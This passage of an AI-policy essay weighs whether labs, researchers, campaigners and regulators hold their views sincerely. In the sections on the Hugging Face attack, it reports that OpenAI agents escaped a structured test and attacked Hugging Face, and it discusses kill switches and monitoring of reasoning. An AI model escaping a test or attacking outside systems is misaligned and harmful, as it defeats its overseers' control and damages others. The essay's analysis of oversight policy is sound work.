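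The leaked bill is the strongest evidence of motive. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates the June essay to the 11th, one day before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. Amodei therefore asked for a government power to block models before officials had used such a power on Anthropic's. Four months later, the company's draft weakened that power. Anthropic may have learned that officials can misuse the power, which would be new evidence about remedies, or it may have been protecting its products.

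Amodei is unusual in being equally ready to forecast benefits and harms. In September he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and a few paragraphs later gave his 6-to-12-month warning of an internet takeover. He gives no calculation for either timeline. By his own figures, drugs take 7 to 8 years to get through regulation, so without reform a cure would have to enter the process within about three years to be available in ten.

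He treats the two forecasts differently when he discusses policy. He wants drug regulators to start writing standards now for AI methods that do not yet work, but he says "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves" about AI rules stricter than those he proposes. He can partly defend this difference because drug regulation is already demanding while AI regulation is not, and because he does want governments to prepare to respond faster. Still, someone who expects both changes to come quickly has the same reason to prepare early for each.

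Anthropic's most informative sacrifice is its promise to give outside evaluators the access that employees have, which Amodei reported in November it had begun to carry out. This access would risk exposing a company that was deceiving the public, but a company with little to hide gives up little by granting it. How informative the access is depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. The six-week delay to pretraining is less informative because nobody outside the company knows how much Anthropic loses by it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. If the move lasts, Anthropic would give up more than it does with a short delay, and outsiders could check the move if the company published a headcount.

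### Kapoor and Narayanan

Narayanan and Kapoor have said more than most about what would prove them wrong. In November 2025 they and three of their main opponents wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if companies developed and deployed "strong AGI" within ten years, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. In an earlier conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra asked Narayanan about a nearer-term test. He said it would significantly change his assessment if a general-purpose assistant available in 2025 or 2026 could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want to use it.

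Narayanan and Kapoor do not fully meet the fourth test, because they leave room to keep their thesis even if events seem to go against it. They say their framework might still hold if strong AGI arrived gradually. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also locates the core of the thesis in its account of how AI and society affect each other, "not any of the specific impacts", so a failed prediction about impacts would not refute that core.

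Their strongest motive is professional. The guide calls the original essay the most influential thing either of them had done. They renamed their newsletter after it, planned a book for 2027 and founded a research organisation around a closely related view. People who have invested this much in an idea find it harder to give up. However, they publicly admitted that they had misjudged companies' precautions, and they put AI self-improvement, the development most likely to undermine the framework, at the top of their research agenda.

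Kapoor and Narayanan support compulsory transparency, and in the joint essay they want auditors to examine models during training as well as at the end, though Jotwell's reviewer takes their argument to mean that new AI safety laws would be premature and would aim at the wrong targets.

### Pause campaigners

The AI Futures Project has published revisions that made its own campaign look less urgent. Between April and November 2025, its three main forecasters moved their median dates for strong AGI from 2028 to 2030, from 2031 to 2035, and from 2031 to 2033. A group that cared only about alarming people would not have published these changes. Its longer forecast can also be refuted. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that a self-improvement loop would begin in "the next 2 - 10 years", so the forecast is wrong if no loop has begun by 2035. It is suspicious, however, that the group wants a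 pause wherever the date moves. Its reason is that it expects a long gap between superintelligence and adequate safety work, but it has not said what evidence would make that gap look small.

MIRI is harder to judge. It has warned of extinction consistently, but its fame and influence depend on people taking that warning seriously. The best evidence of its sincerity is that it publishes its reasoning in steps that others can dispute. In the discussion under *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a commenter objects that Amodei treats part of the pessimists' case as a "hidden assumption" when it is "a carefully argued conclusion". If the commenter is right, critics can find the argument for that conclusion and challenge it. But MIRI has not announced which result, by which date, would lead it to accept further development, so it fails the fourth test for the same reason as the companies it opposes.

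Individuals sometimes show sincerity more clearly than organisations do. Sinha mentions the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned publicly in September and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Giving up a job at a company about to sell shares is good evidence that someone means what he says, although it doesn't show that he is right.

### Opponents of state AI laws

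The fifth entry matters most for judging supporters of the ten-year moratorium. Those mainly concerned that legislators needed time to learn should have wanted a way to act on what they learned, but the moratorium had no exception for a new danger. Supporters who relied only on other arguments, such as competition with China, neither pass nor fail.

The writers provide better evidence of honest judgment than the moratorium's text does. Thierer treats AI's benefits and harms as equally unknown. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) uses Amodei's own concessions about uncertainty to urge restraint on legislators. It also adopts his point that any effort to gather evidence must be able to reveal an absence of danger. That demand is fair, because a reporting system that can only detect danger can't help legislators judge when to be less concerned. Those who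 accept the demand are also committed to collecting the evidence, which a ban on state disclosure laws would have made harder.

### European and American regulators

The European Commission fails the fifth test because it cites unpredictability to justify its flexible powers but asks for demonstrable harm before using them. An overworked agency that wants to avoid mistakes would behave the same way.

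The US administration fails the first test more plainly than anyone else in the table. It publicly rejected licensing, then required a licence in a private letter. The strongest evidence in its favour is that it acted against its own deregulatory policy when officials thought they saw a danger, and restricted OpenAI as well as the company it was fighting in court.

The administration's later course is harder to defend. Sinha reports that Trump said at the United Nations in September that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". A week later he and six companies signed an accord. Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The main new evidence since June was an attack that one of those companies had failed to prevent or recognise, which is a reason to rely less on companies policing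 themselves. Officials may have had a better reason for their course, but outsiders would look for it in the framework, which was withheld.

### Who had committed before the attack

The attack on Hugging Face can be used to check every actor's claims, because all of them had published something by July 2026. The joint essay improves Kapoor and Narayanan's record here. In it, eight months before the attack, both sides wrote that AI systems would remain misaligned, often in ways that tests did not detect, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. Kapoor and Narayanan did not trust the models, but they mistakenly trusted companies' precautions.

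OpenAI had written about catastrophic risk from superintelligent systems, which is some distance from predicting that its own test would get out.

Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the attack in support. Their draft was dated 13 July, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, three days before anyone outside the companies knew of the attack. They had therefore decided, without relying on the attack, that large developers should be able to shut down their most powerful models. But they had not foreseen that the danger would come from a test. The bill requires developers to report certain events only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test.

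Regulators had also paid little attention to internal models. The American review covered only models being prepared for release, and the model behind most of the attack was not one of them. SB 53 covered internal models only through summaries of their risks, and supporters of the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing even that, because they thought waiting was safe. The attack counts against that view more directly than against any other position in the table.

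### What changed and what stayed

Some actors changed their framing but kept their policy. Kapoor and Narayanan first discussed self-improvement in a footnote and later made it a stated condition of their thesis, but they still favour resilience. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates but still wants a pause. In Congress, supporters of overriding state laws first argued for a learning period and later for a single federal standard.

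This pattern is expected when people chose the policy before the argument, but it also appears when a policy makes sense under several framings. An earlier statement can help to tell the two explanations apart. Kapoor and Narayanan had said from the start that their policy should not depend on one forecast. Supporters of a learning period had not said this, and their aim lasted longer than the argument, which suggests that for some of them ignorance was never the main reason. The sponsors of the 2026 bills do not necessarily share that motive, since they offered federal safety rules in return.

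Between 2023 and June 2026, Anthropic changed its policy but mostly kept its framing. Amodei explained the change by saying that Mythos Preview had shown what form one danger takes, a reason outsiders can check. The Trump administration also kept its framing, describing AI throughout as a race, while it moved from deregulation to restriction and then to a voluntary accord. It published no comparable reason for either move, so it deserves less credit for the same pattern.

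In September 2026, after a summer of faster research and a real attack, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave more weight to feedback than before and asked for slower progress. The timing fits well with the companies honestly changing their views in response to events. It fits self-interest less well than critics suppose, because both companies were near the lead and would have gained from keeping up the pace if they thought it was safe. But a leading company can also gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position, and neither had asked for such a rule when it was behind.

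MIRI and the Commission changed neither their framing nor their basic policy, which is the hardest pattern to interpret. MIRI may have been right from the start, or it may have stopped considering opposing arguments, and the record so far fits both explanations.

### Where the tests disagree

The tests can point in opposite directions for Anthropic. The October draft counts against it on the second test, while its refusal of certain military work and its delayed training run may count in its favour on the sixth. Under the invented ratios used earlier, a switch without new evidence multiplies the odds that Anthropic is motivated rather than honest by 5, and a costly action multiplies them by 0.4. Starting from even odds, one of each gives odds of 2, or a probability of 67%. If the delay also counts as a costly action and is independent of the refusal, the odds fall to 0.8 and the probability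 to 44%. Whether Anthropic looks more motivated than honest therefore depends on how much the six-week delay cost it, which only the company knows.

An actor can also do worse on the first test by being candid. OpenAI looks inconsistent because it let a scientist and a lobbyist describe self-improvement differently in the same week. If it had forced both to use the same words, the public would have learned less about what its scientists think.

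Some decisions make sense for either of two motives, so the decision alone doesn't show which one mattered more. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users mainly to keep that reasoning free from pressure and so useful for monitoring. In a footnote he gives a second reason, that hiding it stopped competitors from training their models on it. He says the first reason always mattered more, but OpenAI would have made the same choice if that reason had mattered less.

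He also recalls a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague, having seen early results from reasoning models, wondered how to alert people to machines that would become smarter than them. If many of OpenAI's scientists shared that view, Altman's calm testimony in 2025 left out a concern they took very seriously, unless hindsight has sharpened the memory. Emails from that summer would settle this better than any of the six tests, and the lawsuits now under way in California could bring them into court.
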